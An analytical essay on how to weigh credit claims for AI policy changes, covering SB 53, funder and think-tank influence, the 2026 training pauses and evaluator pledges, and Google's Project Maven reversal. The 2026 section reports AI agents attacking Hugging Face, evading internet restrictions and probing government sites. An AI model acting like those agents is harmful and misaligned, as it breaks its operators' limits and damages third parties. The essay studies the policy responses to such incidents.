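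Campaign groups need to show results to donors, and politicians need to show them to voters. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members of Congress put much of their effort into "credit claiming", or persuading people that they personally made the government do something welcome. One member among hundreds cannot plausibly claim a whole federal law, so Mayhew expected members to claim smaller things, such as a grant to their district. A governor who signs a bill, or the senator who wrote it, can claim much more.

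Other people gain by playing down influence. A company that admits it gave in to a petition can expect another, so it prefers to describe the change as its own decision. Officials are supposed to decide on the merits, so they deny that lobbyists influenced them. An inside adviser keeps quiet about their role because an official who gets the credit is more likely to ask for advice again.

Opponents of a policy often exaggerate the influence of the people behind it. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz claimed that AI companies were shaping the Biden administration's policy "from the inside" through fellows with outside funding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

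The public record probably gives too much credit to campaign groups and whoever sponsored or signed the measure, and too little to lobbyists, private advisers and junior officials. It also makes company decisions look more voluntary than they were. Efforts that backfired rarely appear in it, because nobody wants to claim them.

People also explain wins and losses differently. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed Governor Newsom's veto of a chatbot bill it had sponsored on the industry's "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign." When he signed two online safety bills, the group thanked him and the legislators. Both explanations may be right, but someone who read only these statements would conclude that lobbyists decide which bills fail and good leaders decide which ones pass.

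### How likely is the statement if it is false?

Likelihood ratios work for statements as well as for documents. The useful question is how likely the speaker would have been to make the claim if it were false. The next table applies this to the claim that a law needed a particular campaign group's work, starting from a probability of 0.3. The figures are illustrative:

| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the law needed the group | Chance if it did not | New probability |
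|---|---|---|---|
| The group says it helped pass the law | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| The governor's spokesperson says he made up his own mind | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| An opponent of the law says the group secretly controlled it | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| A governor's aide who dislikes the group says its memo changed his mind | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| The group says the law would have passed without it | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

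The group's claim of credit hardly changes the estimate, because the group would nearly always make it, whether or not it was true. The aide is unlikely to make such a statement either way, but is ten times as likely to make it if it is true. The statements in the last two rows are admissions against interest, meaning statements that harm the speaker's own interests.

Silence can also be evidence. With the same figures, if a group that would normally claim credit says nothing, the probability that it caused the change falls from 0.3 to about one in eight. This doesn't apply to inside advisers, who would keep quiet either way.

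Honest people can be wrong about their own influence. A campaigner who says "we made no difference" may not know that an official read the group's briefing. Vague wording is another problem, because a group that sent one letter can truthfully say it "contributed" to a law even if the letter changed nothing.

### What people said about SB 53

When Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, nearly everyone involved put out a statement. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) includes statements from the governor, the bill's sponsor Scott Wiener and the leaders of the governor's expert group. KQED collected others from Encode, Anthropic and Meta. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three co-sponsoring groups, published its own account, *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025). Common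 Sense Media had praised the bill slightly earlier, while it was awaiting Newsom's decision, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, published by Wiener's office.

| Speaker | What they credited | Reason to say so |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's office | The expert report he had called for | Shows leadership to voters |
| Wiener | The governor, for setting up the expert group and helping to refine the bill | Keeps the governor's goodwill |
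| Leaders of the expert group | Their report, whose principles the law "moves us towards" | Shows that the report mattered |
| Encode | Its work with Wiener and Newsom | Shows results to donors |
| Economic Security California Action | A "multi-year campaign" led by Wiener and the co-sponsors | Shows results to donors |
| Anthropic | Its work with Wiener to "bring industry to the table" | Looks responsible |
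| Meta | Nobody, but it called the law a "positive step" | Looks cooperative |
| Common Sense Media | Wiener and the governor's expert group | Encourages the governor to sign |

Almost all of these statements can be true together. The campaigners and Wiener may have kept the idea alive after the veto of SB 1047, the expert report may have supplied principles, and the governor's staff and Anthropic may have worked on the text. Nobody in the table claimed that the law would have failed without them, which is the claim a funder would most want to test.

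The accounts differ most over where the law came from. The governor's office traced it to the expert group's report and did not mention his veto of SB 1047. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), from the co-sponsor's sister organisation, also credited the group, but noted that Newsom had set it up after that veto. Wiener introduced SB 53 in February 2025, according to Tech Policy Press, and the final report came out in June, so the report cannot have produced the bill. It could have shaped the amendments, because the group published a draft in March and Wiener had said in February that he was "closely monitoring" its work. Comparing the February text with the later versions would show how much closer the bill came to the report.

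Some of the praise is weak evidence because the speaker had a motive to offer it. A senator who wants a governor's signature, now or later, has good reason to thank the governor's experts. When Newsom signed SB 813 on independent assessments of AI systems in 2026, Senator Jerry McNerney's office also credited the governor's panel. McNerney's added claim that the law put one of the panel's main recommendations into effect is more useful, because anyone can check it against the report. Common Sense Media's praise came from Bruce Reed, its head of AI, who had put together the White House commitments in 2023. Wiener's office described SB 53 as writing companies' voluntary commitments into law, so Reed was probably praising a bill that built on his own work.

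Meta welcomed the law, but Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025) described the signing as the end of a "lobbying battle" with companies including OpenAI and Meta. A company can fight a bill, win changes to it and then sincerely welcome the result. According to Gutierrez's *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, Newsom said the law worked with companies without "submitting to industry", but he would very probably have said that whether or not he had given way to them.

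None of these speakers claimed credit for removing the requirement to hire an outside evaluator, one of the most important changes to the bill. Companies would not want to be seen weakening a safety law, the governor would not want to appear to have yielded to them, and the sponsors had no reason to publicize a loss. Someone involved in the removal probably had at least as much influence as several people in the table.

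### The exchange over CeSIA

Charbel-Raphael's post on invisible policy work partly credited CeSIA with some outcomes. A commenter who also worked in French AI policy thought that attribution was very hard to measure and that CeSIA was unlikely to have produced those outcomes. The commenter wrote that Charbel-Raphael should give more weight to his own admission that he didn't really know.

Charbel-Raphael replied that the list consisted of open questions, but he accepted that putting major outcomes next to a remark about CeSIA's involvement flattered the organisation. Charbel-Raphael then edited the post to state that CeSIA "was not in the vast majority of those rooms". He also named four outcomes that he did attribute to CeSIA and that others could check, or soon would be able to:

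- Questions in the G7's reporting framework for AI companies, known as the Hiroshima process, including one on protecting whistleblowers.
- The section on AI behaviour in UNESCO's report on red lines.
- An interview with Yoshua Bengio on the channel of Hugo Travers, a popular French news YouTuber. CeSIA spent less than a day arranging it, and it has had more than 600,000 views.
- An opinion poll that found about nine to one support in France for AI red lines.

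The edit is an admission against interest, since it reduces the credit readers would give his organisation. The four named outcomes are better evidence than the original list, but the public can mostly check only that they exist. The published questionnaire can show that it includes a question on whistleblowers, but only earlier drafts or another participant can show who asked for it. Bengio or Travers could confirm the introduction, although Travers might have interviewed Bengio anyway. The poll is the easiest to verify, but it is a tool for changing policy, not a policy change. The interview and the poll are also public work, so they do little to show that invisible work matters.

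The commenter's doubts need discounting too. Someone in the same small field may compete with CeSIA for access or funding, and would miss much of CeSIA's private work even if it succeeded. Suppose the probability that CeSIA influenced an outcome starts at 0.5, and that a colleague would have noticed the influence three times in ten. Hearing that the colleague saw no sign of it should lower the probability only to 0.41.

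The edit settled most of the commenter's worry about credit, but a more serious worry remained. The commenter argued that invisible work has no "correction loop", because nobody criticises it and its failures stay hidden and don't hurt its authors' reputations. If only three or four people in a government matter, one clumsy organisation can end everyone else's access without any of them finding out. An adviser who wants to stay trusted also has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. The commenter wanted advisers to state openly what they believe and why, not to do less inside work.

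Charbel-Raphael accepts much of this. He warns in the post that pushing too hard in a meeting can ruin a relationship, and that an adviser who never voices the real concern risks becoming a sycophant. He also writes that reputation is everything in these small circles, which implies some correction, since officials can stop calling an adviser who wastes their time. But funders and other groups cannot see this, and even the adviser may never learn why the calls stopped. An organisation could partly fix this by giving a trusted outsider dated copies of its memos and the names of officials who could confirm the memos' effect after leaving office.

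Charbel-Raphael's measure of success is also open to question. One of his main indicators is how often official documents that will change AI policy cite CeSIA's recommendations. He reports an objection from Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI that officials cite only language they already find acceptable. A high count could therefore mean that officials influenced CeSIA's recommendations more than the reverse. To his credit, Charbel-Raphael takes this objection seriously. But he also urges funders to notice their bias towards visible results, and organisations like his would probably benefit if they agreed.

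### A funder with two audiences

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had reasons both to claim influence and to deny it. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellowship ran through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit. Critics said the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from present harms. Fortune (2023) described the funder as "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

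After that, almost everyone involved had a reason to make the fellows sound unimportant. Horizon's director told Politico that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said the senator decided his own policy, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". They would probably have said these things whether or not the fellows had influence. The statements could also be true even if the fellows had a good deal of influence, because a fellow can draft a bill under supervision while the senator makes the decisions.

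Documents written for other readers give a fuller picture. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' tasks. The funder's spokesperson told Politico that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Yet the grant record, Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, shows $2,869,940 for a fellowship that then carried the funder's name. The fellowship trained people and matched them with host organisations. The spokesperson explained that Horizon's founders had run it as consultants, so both accounts may be accurate. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for donors, stressed that every fellow who finished had stayed in policy or public service, but this doesn't show what the fellows changed.

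Five months after the Politico article, Open Philanthropy's chief executive told a friendlier audience that its funding had played a "(sometimes modest) role" in important developments of 2023 (Berger, 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*). The clearest example was the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, because a grantee, the Center for AI Safety, had organised it. Berger also wrote that other grantees had "contributed to" the UK's AI Safety Summit and the American executive order.

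Open Philanthropy had been funding this field since 2015, when few others did, so some grantee was almost certain to take part in any big AI policy event. Berger could therefore have written the same sentence even if the grants had made no difference to either event. He also gave his opinion that without Open Philanthropy's efforts "policymakers would have been slower to act", which is more useful because a researcher could test a claim about timing. In the same post he acknowledged that some people thought the organisation had too much influence, and the phrase "sometimes modest" would have reassured them.

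In a later and even vaguer essay, *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen list SB 53 and companies' safety policies among work they find valuable, "some but not all of which we have funded". A reader cannot tell whether the organisation paid for any work on SB 53, so the list shouldn't count as a credit claim.

### The RAND Corporation and the executive order

RAND, a think tank, received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI. That month one of its researchers, Jeff Alstott, emailed a proposal for licensing AI developers to members of the Omidyar Network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the network's members to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND told Politico that he asked this because the proposal was not final. The email is good evidence of private lobbying,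 but secrecy does not show that the lobbying worked, and no federal licensing law followed.

RAND's role in Biden's executive order is a stronger case. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports that Cruz asked RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to explain that role in detail. In his letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND helped draft it. He added that a spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter also cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. That section contains the duty to share safety test results. The Associated Press account of the order did not explain where that duty came from.

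Cruz opposed the order, so he had a motive to exaggerate. His point that it included all six recommendations from a RAND official's testimony to Congress shows only preference attainment, meaning that the outcome matched what RAND wanted. But Matheny and the spokesperson agreed that RAND had contributed, though they differed over how much. Matheny's statement could be a boast or an admission, depending on his audience. A chief executive has reason to impress his own staff but little reason to volunteer the same thing to a hostile senator. The drafts would be much better evidence than either man's description of them.

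### When an admission is really costly

The admissions in Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 are not equally informative. The organisation's chief executive called that year's policy progress "disappointing", but he could hardly have called it anything else after Newsom publicly vetoed SB 1047 and Congress passed no meaningful AI law. He wrote that the organisation had been too slow to increase its spending on technical safety research. That admission also supports the case for more spending, at a time when the organisation was looking for other donors to work with.

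He went further against his own interests when he wondered whether "avoidable oversteps from safety advocates" had contributed to the backlash against regulation. A funder of AI safety work gains little by suggesting that such work may have done harm, although he was criticising advocates in general more than his own decisions. In a footnote, he added that the original version of the California bill seemed to have mobilised some thoughtful and influential opponents. He also said it was hard to tell how much of the opposition was inevitable. The opponents themselves could best settle that by saying when they first organised and whether they did so because of the bill.

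## Separating advocacy from incidents and new AI capabilities

An alarming incident is sometimes the best explanation for a change. Within three months of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused parts of their training, the heads of four AI companies had called for slower progress or backed the call, and six companies had signed the White House Accord. No open letter since 2023 had led to comparable changes. Anyone who credits advocates with these changes has to show that the attack alone would not have produced them.

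### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how events and advocacy combine. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Occasionally a disaster or a change of government makes officials want to act. During this short period, which he called a policy window, they may accept a proposal that had no chance before. Officials in a hurry usually adopt a policy that specialists have spent years refining rather than invent one, so advocates matter mainly by having a proposal ready when the window opens.

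In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied the disasters that open such windows. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Its effect on policy depends partly on whether an organised group of experts or campaigners is there to use it.

The Hugging Face attack roughly fits this definition. It did little damage but suggested that a more capable group of agents could do far more. A new AI capability fits less well, because a company usually discovers it in private tests. If a company slows down because of results outsiders have not seen, its employees may have influenced the decision, but campaigners cannot have done so by publicizing those results.

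Made-up numbers show how an event and a proposal can depend on each other. Suppose these are the chances that a company lets in outside evaluators in a given year:

| | No proposal ready | Proposal ready |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Incident | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Having the proposal ready adds 0.40 to the probability of the policy change if an incident happens, but only 0.04 in a quiet year. If the chance of an incident is one in five, the advocates' expected contribution at the start of the year is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.112. More than 70% of that comes from the possibility of an incident. A funder who judged the advocates after a quiet year would see almost no effect.

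### Three tests

The content test is to check whether a company's response to an event used ideas that advocates had already written down. If it did, the advocates may have shaped the response, though the company could have had the same ideas independently. If it used none of their ideas, they could still have affected its timing.

In the comparison test, the evaluator checks whether similar actors that the event did not directly affect also responded. If only the company that suffered the incident acts, its own legal and technical problems are a likely cause. If others act too, they may be responding to the news or to pressure on the whole industry.

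The quiet-period test is to check whether the same advocacy achieved anything before the event. If it did, the event was not necessary for every gain. If it achieved nothing for years, the event was probably a major cause of the change, although the change may also have depended on having a proposal ready.

The rival explanations also make different predictions about each step in 2026:

| Step | Inside staff | Outside pressure | Incident or new capability | Commercial or legal interest |
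|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February revision | Staff defend the pledge or write its replacement | No loosening | No change without a new danger | Loosening as competition grows |
| Training pauses | Pauses follow the company's written policy | Pauses follow a peak in campaigning | Pauses cover the training that went wrong | Pauses are short and limit liability |
| Evaluator pledges | Terms come from people already doing the work | Terms match public demands | Evaluators examine agents and containment | Rivals match the promise but narrow the terms |
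| White House Accord | Detailed technical duties | A public gesture while concern is high | Rules on containing agents | No penalties, and mostly existing practice |

### February to June: before the attack

Advocates had won real commitments without an incident. The clearest examples are if-then commitments, in which a company promises to have certain protections in place if a model gains a dangerous ability, and to delay the model if necessary. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) reported that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed frameworks, and that sixteen companies had announced that they would have one by early 2025. In it, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he had helped to develop the idea in 2023 and had privately encouraged companies to adopt it. This inside work therefore passes the quiet-period test, although rapid progress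 in AI models in 2023 may have made companies more willing to listen.

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the most demanding part of its commitment, a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Commercial interest predicts this change much better than the other explanations do. But the new policy also relied on published Risk Reports, which outside evaluators later reviewed.

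New capabilities then changed what Anthropic asked of governments. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for policy to move faster. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that he wanted qualified third parties to test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency able to block dangerous models. Anthropic had previously backed state transparency laws, but Amodei argued that these were no longer enough, citing the company's experience with Mythos, which had shown serious cybersecurity risks. His essay came out a month before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot explain his support for compulsory outside testing.

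At about the same time, Charbel-Raphael (2026) argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that good safety practices already existed but the will to apply them was missing. He thought Anthropic's Fable 5 model had opened a brief window of attention. He acknowledged that he had a stake in this conclusion, but his account, written before the attack, is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts.

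### July and August: the attack, the letter and the pauses

The attack took place on 11–13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). In the same month, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a slowdown. The letter combines inside and outside advocacy, because its signatories built the models but made their case in public. To estimate how much the attack contributed to the letter, a researcher would need the dated first draft and a daily count of signatures. If the draft predates the attack, the attack could explain why people signed the letter but not why it was written.

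On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

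These pauses mostly covered the kinds of work that had gone wrong, as the incident explanation predicts. OpenAI's other reason for pausing, the early evidence about Astra, mattered because of the company's Preparedness Framework, which fits the inside-staff explanation. The pauses were closer to if-then commitments, because the companies stopped particular work while they improved its safeguards. They had little in common with the general six-month halt that the 2023 open letter requested.

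Anthropic paused although its agents had not attacked Hugging Face. The comparison test is less informative here than it seems, because Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents of its own. A better test would be whether a leading developer with no known incident changed its training that August.

In September OpenAI stopped training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the decision to an agent that had got past internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press tied the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. Both accounts give incidents as the immediate cause, but they disagree about which ones.

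After the attack, OpenAI would probably have paused something even without a safety movement, perhaps two times in three. A company whose agents have broken into another firm has legal reasons to stop them, and it cannot sell agents without being able to contain them. Without the attack, the evidence about Astra might still have led to a pause, perhaps one time in four. These are rough guesses, and OpenAI's internal messages from the days before the announcement would be much better evidence.

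### September: Amodei's essay and the evaluator pledges

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that companies slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do. He also committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "employee-like access", roughly the access its own staff have. Altman said that day that OpenAI would do the same.

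Amodei did not name the employees' letter as a reason, but he used its title as the name of his plan and linked to its website. This is good evidence that he knew of the letter and adopted its framing, but it does not show that the letter changed his mind, since he could have borrowed the title after deciding.

The resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, was another possible influence that week. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), a Hungarian report, noted that the essay appeared days after Coxon had resigned over safety and given a series of interviews. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought the resignation had made safety concerns mainstream, which would help the essay's reception. The resignation may also have affected when Amodei published. Dated drafts of the essay would show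 whether he had planned the pledge before Coxon resigned.

Commercial interest is a serious rival explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to list its shares. A slowdown could help a leader keep its position. Ojha had already answered a similar charge in June, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, by noting that Amodei made the same arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead.

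Ojha's point is strong for regulation and outside testing, but weaker for the call for a slower pace. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down had made "little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By the time he changed his position on pace, Anthropic had become a leader and models had become much more capable, so the timing fits both commercial interest and the reasons he gave.

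The evaluator pledge has a clearer history. Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* describes how Beth Barnes, who founded the organisation now called METR, left OpenAI in 2022 because she thought a neutral outside organisation should test AI models. By 2024, METR had worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Another METR review at Anthropic, on the speed of AI progress, was also under way before the pledge. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, saying that Anthropic and METR began planning this review earlier in the year and that it was separate from the pledge.

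The pledge therefore passes the content test. Without METR's earlier work, Anthropic might still have promised some kind of audit, but the chance of a promise this specific in September 2026 would have been perhaps one in ten.

Altman's quick response suggests that competition mattered too. Amodei describes one way competition can work in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, employees can influence a rival company without working there. Amodei has a stake in this account because it supports Anthropic's claim that it improves the industry by competing in it.

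### What the companies had delivered by December

The pledges were promises, so they don't show what the evaluators actually received. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, appeared six days after the pledges. Its more than 100 signatories asked that evaluators be independent of the companies, keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their access. In negotiations, both companies sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters reporting carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

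Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. This is how the terms compare:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees with the widest access, and others with less | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and most systems available to its risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, code, data and staff; no internal Slack messages |
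| Publication | No veto over METR's findings; METR can publicly challenge redactions | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Anthropic largely kept its promise. The NDTV report cites a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open. METR published its proposed terms the day before the announcement, and Reuters had reported on the dispute earlier that week. The press coverage may have helped settle the last details, but it probably came too late to explain the whole agreement. In September, Amodei had also promised publication without editorial control, so we cannot credit the open letter with that term.

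OpenAI delivered much less than Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. The accord calls for much less than "employee-like access", so presenting the programme this way made partial delivery of the pledge look complete.

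Development had not slowed by the end of October either. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in development, and that Anthropic had removed from the published report most of the evidence METR thought most useful. The review mostly covered work done before the essay, so it is weak evidence that Amodei broke his word, but it does show that his call had no quick effect.

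Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next advanced model from November to January. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that the delay was at least six weeks, that it was meant to protect the model better and improve its behaviour, and that Amodei ruled out a security incident as the cause. Unless he was hiding one, this is the best evidence from 2026 that a company slowed down without an immediate incident to force it. Commercial interest would have favoured starting on time, at least in the short run, though a reputation for caution might help a company about to sell shares.

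Amodei announced the delay on 30 November along with proposals for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the proposals included mandatory independent tests and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait itself. The difference suggests how much longer Anthropic thinks it can wait if its rivals have to do the same. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also describes the voluntary steps the company had already taken.

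### The White House Accord

The accord of 29 September needs a separate explanation. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had both rejected a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Nvidia signed the accord, alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The accord was probably not an attempt to slow anything down, since both supporters and opponents of a slowdown could sign it.

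Its content is most consistent with commercial and legal motives. It carries no penalties, and the companies already had or had promised some of the controls it calls for. If it were mainly a response to the attack, we would expect it to address containing agents. If employees or technical advisers had shaped most of it, we would expect more precise terms for the evaluators' access.

The attack may explain why the accord appeared when it did. Public concern gave the White House a reason to announce something, and Amodei's essay had made outside evaluation an obvious choice. But the government did not need an incident to act. It had already ordered a voluntary testing scheme in June because of what new models could do, and the Biden administration had obtained similar commitments in 2023 without an incident. Without the attack, there might have been a one in three chance of some such agreement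 by the end of 2026. The accord probably mentioned outside evaluators partly because of earlier safety work, since Anthropic and OpenAI had promised them 17 days before. That contribution was small, because the phrase "auditors or evaluators" let the companies decide what access to give.

### Did the incident do more than the letters?

The case for the incident as the cause rests mainly on timing. No leading company paused after the 2023 letter asked for it, but OpenAI paused within about five weeks of the attack. Amodei named the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He still thought the 2023 proposal had been a mistake, so advocates cannot easily claim to have persuaded him.

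However, companies could have responded to the attack by improving their security and carrying on, especially as the damage was small. METR had investigated the attack and published its findings in August, and Amodei linked to them when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective". Without people who could explain how the agents had cooperated, others might have treated the attack as an ordinary security failure. The safety field therefore contributed some of the alarm, as well as the evaluators and the language of pacing.

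The evidence suggests that the attack was the main reason for the timing of the summer pauses, and that earlier safety work shaped much of the content of the evaluator pledges. The 2023 letter deserves less credit than the people who built testing organisations, though it may have helped them recruit staff or raise money. The employees' letter deserves more credit than the 2023 letter because Amodei took up its title within two months, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether he would have published the same plan without it.

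## Judging company reversals after protest or press exposure

The training pauses of 2026 are hard to explain because an attack, an open letter and new test results all came within a few weeks of one another. The record tends to be clearer when a company drops a contract or rule after its staff protest or a journalist exposes it. That record usually includes the old and new policies, a dated trigger and the name of the executive who announced the change. The company also often acts soon after the trigger, which leaves little time for other causes.

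As a rough example of how much the interval matters, suppose a company would have rewritten its staff contracts about once every two years anyway, on no particular date. The chance that it would do so by coincidence the day after a critical article is about 1 in 730, while the chance that it would do so within the three months after the article is about 1 in 8.

There are rival explanations besides coincidence. Reporters normally ask for comment before they publish, so the company may have been preparing its answer for days. Reporters may also have heard about the policy because people inside the company were already arguing over it, in which case the argument could have caused both the article and the reversal.

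### How a reversal can mislead

A company that had already decided to change course may announce the change during a protest, and the protesters will claim credit for it. A company may also change its wording and carry on as before, stop doing the work itself while selling services to the firm that takes over, or quietly go back on the decision once people have stopped watching. It therefore helps to fill in the template separately for whether the company reversed, what it gave up and how long the change lasted.

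### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to label objects in drone footage. Reports in The Intercept (2018) and other outlets give this timeline:

- September 2017: Google wins a share of the work through ECS Federal, a contractor that keeps Google's name out of the announcement.
- March 2018: Gizmodo and The Intercept reveal Google's role.
- Spring 2018: more than 3,100 employees sign a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. The count later passes 4,000. About a dozen employees resign, and over 700 academics sign a letter of their own.
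- 31 May 2018: The Intercept publishes internal emails about the deal.
- 1 June 2018: Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, tells staff that Google will not seek a follow-on contract.
- 7 June 2018: Google publishes AI principles that rule out weapons.
- March 2019: the contract ends.
- 4 February 2025: Google replaces the principles, and the weapons pledge disappears.

The protest and the publicity around it best explain Google's decision on 1 June not to renew the contract. Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) quotes Gizmodo's account, from three sources at the meeting, that Greene told employees the backlash was terrible for the company. This is close to an admission against interest, but she had a reason to show employees that she had listened. A week later, in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*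 (2018), Greene mentioned to customers the calls to cancel the contract but did not say that they had influenced her.

The strongest rival explanation is that the work was ending anyway. Greene also told staff, "We've always said this was an 18-month contract," according to The Washington Times (2018). Google's internal emails make this hard to believe. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported that Google's defence sales team expected $15 million a year at first and eventually $250 million. The team linked Maven to a cloud contract worth billions, and one member called the Pentagon's fast-tracking of Google's security certification "priceless". Salespeople exaggerate, but they wrote this before anyone knew there would be a protest. A company with those hopes would probably have bid again.

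The emails also show that Google foresaw bad publicity. Fei-Fei Li, then Google Cloud's head scientist, warned colleagues that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Google went ahead anyway, so fear of the press alone had not been enough to stop it. The employees' revolt was new in 2018. In their letter, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, they warned that the project would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent".

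The rival explanation, that Google would have acted without the protest, is stronger for the weapons pledge. Greene wrote that Google had seen the need for principles when it first considered the contract, and Associated Press' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that the company had been working on a patchwork of such policies for years. But the employees had asked Google to publish a clear policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, and Google did publish a policy, though a narrower one. It ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

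Google Cloud's sales forecasts from early 2018 would show whether it was counting on a follow-on contract, and a draft of the principles from before March 2018 would show whether they already excluded weapons. Together, these documents would settle most of the question. Without the exposure and the protest, there is perhaps an 85% chance that Google would have sought more Maven work, an estimate based mainly on the emails. The chance that it would have published no weapons pledge is lower, perhaps 70%, because some principles were probably coming anyway.

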